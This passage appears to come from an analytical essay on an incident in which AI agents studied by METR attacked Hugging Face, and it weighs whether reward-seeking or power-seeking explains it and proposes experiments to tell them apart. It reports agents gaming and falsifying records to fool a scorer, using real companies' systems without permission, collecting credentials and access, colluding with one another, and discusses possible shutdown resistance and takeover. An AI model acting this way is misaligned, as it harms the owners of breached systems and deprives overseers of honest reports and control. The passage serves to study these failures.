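People who blame misdirected optimization can point out that the agents' efforts closely followed the score. Agents usually went looking for a way to cheat when their tasks had no proper solution. Nearly every agent METR sampled mentioned the scorer in its reasoning, and the agents lost interest in Hugging Face partly because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. They discussed their cheating openly in their private reasoning and falsified records to fool an automated scorer, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. When they lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, some of those still running decided to wait.

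But the attack doesn't quite fit the narrow definition, since it couldn't have raised anyone's score. Proponents would have to widen the definition to include acts that a system expects to raise its score, and then find out what the system expected.

Some agents also risked their own scores to help the others, running experiments that could end their runs so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. One agent with a large budget left concluded "Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents believed that the imagined check had already ruined their chances, so they may have thought they were giving up little. Others worked on problems that would help only their peers. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain this behavior.

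On the power-seeking account, the attack looks like instrumental convergence. Agents with many different tasks sought the same things, including credentials, shared infrastructure and more capable allies. They used real companies' systems without permission, and two-thirds of the sample showed an interest in access that went beyond any one task. But their goals were similar, because they were all trying to pass the same scorer. Some agents also ended their own runs, which is hard to explain if the aim was to stay in operation, unless the group as a whole was seeking power.

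Researchers who doubt both accounts can find support too. The agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. They sometimes got in each other's way, and several of their theories about the test were wrong. But mere confusion should have led to mistakes with no common purpose, and most of their mistakes served a single one, as one would expect if training had pushed the agents towards a passing score.

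### Evidence that could separate the accounts

METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack. The training records could therefore help explain how it arose. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs strengthened the behaviour.

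If agents in those runs scored higher when they cheated or collected access, they probably learned to do so from a flawed score. If they collected access that didn't raise their scores, and did so more often as training continued, power-seeking would be the better explanation. The records might also show that training rewarded collaboration in general, which would be enough to explain the agents' loyalty to one another.

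Researchers could also repeat the test in a sealed simulation and change one condition at a time:

| Change to the test | If the agents want only a passing score | If the agents want power more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a proper solution | They mostly solve the tasks | They still collect credentials and access |
| The instructions say that only the flag counts | They submit the flag and stop | They keep collecting access while they can |
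| The score is final, but the agents are still running | They accept shutdown | They try to keep running |
| Shutdown would prevent a passing score | They may resist | They may resist |

The last row is close to the question in the essay *The Hugging Face Incident* of whether the AI would resist being turned off if shutdown would prevent it from getting a good score. Such resistance would be alarming, but it would be consistent with both accounts. Resistance after the score was final would be more informative, because the AI would have nothing left to gain from the test.

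Cohen and colleagues argue that even agents that wanted only a passing score might attempt a takeover if it were easy and a high score depended on it. Researchers could test this by making it gradually easier for simulated agents to take control of the scoring, and seeing whether they stopped once they could pass or went on to protect the score from any later correction. Stopping would be evidence against the argument that a reward-seeking agent always has a use for more security. But agents with only a few days to run would have little reason to look further ahead, so the test would also need agents that expected to work for years.

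METR couldn't run such an experiment on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Researchers would need OpenAI to restore it under much tighter controls, or else look for the same behaviour in a related model.
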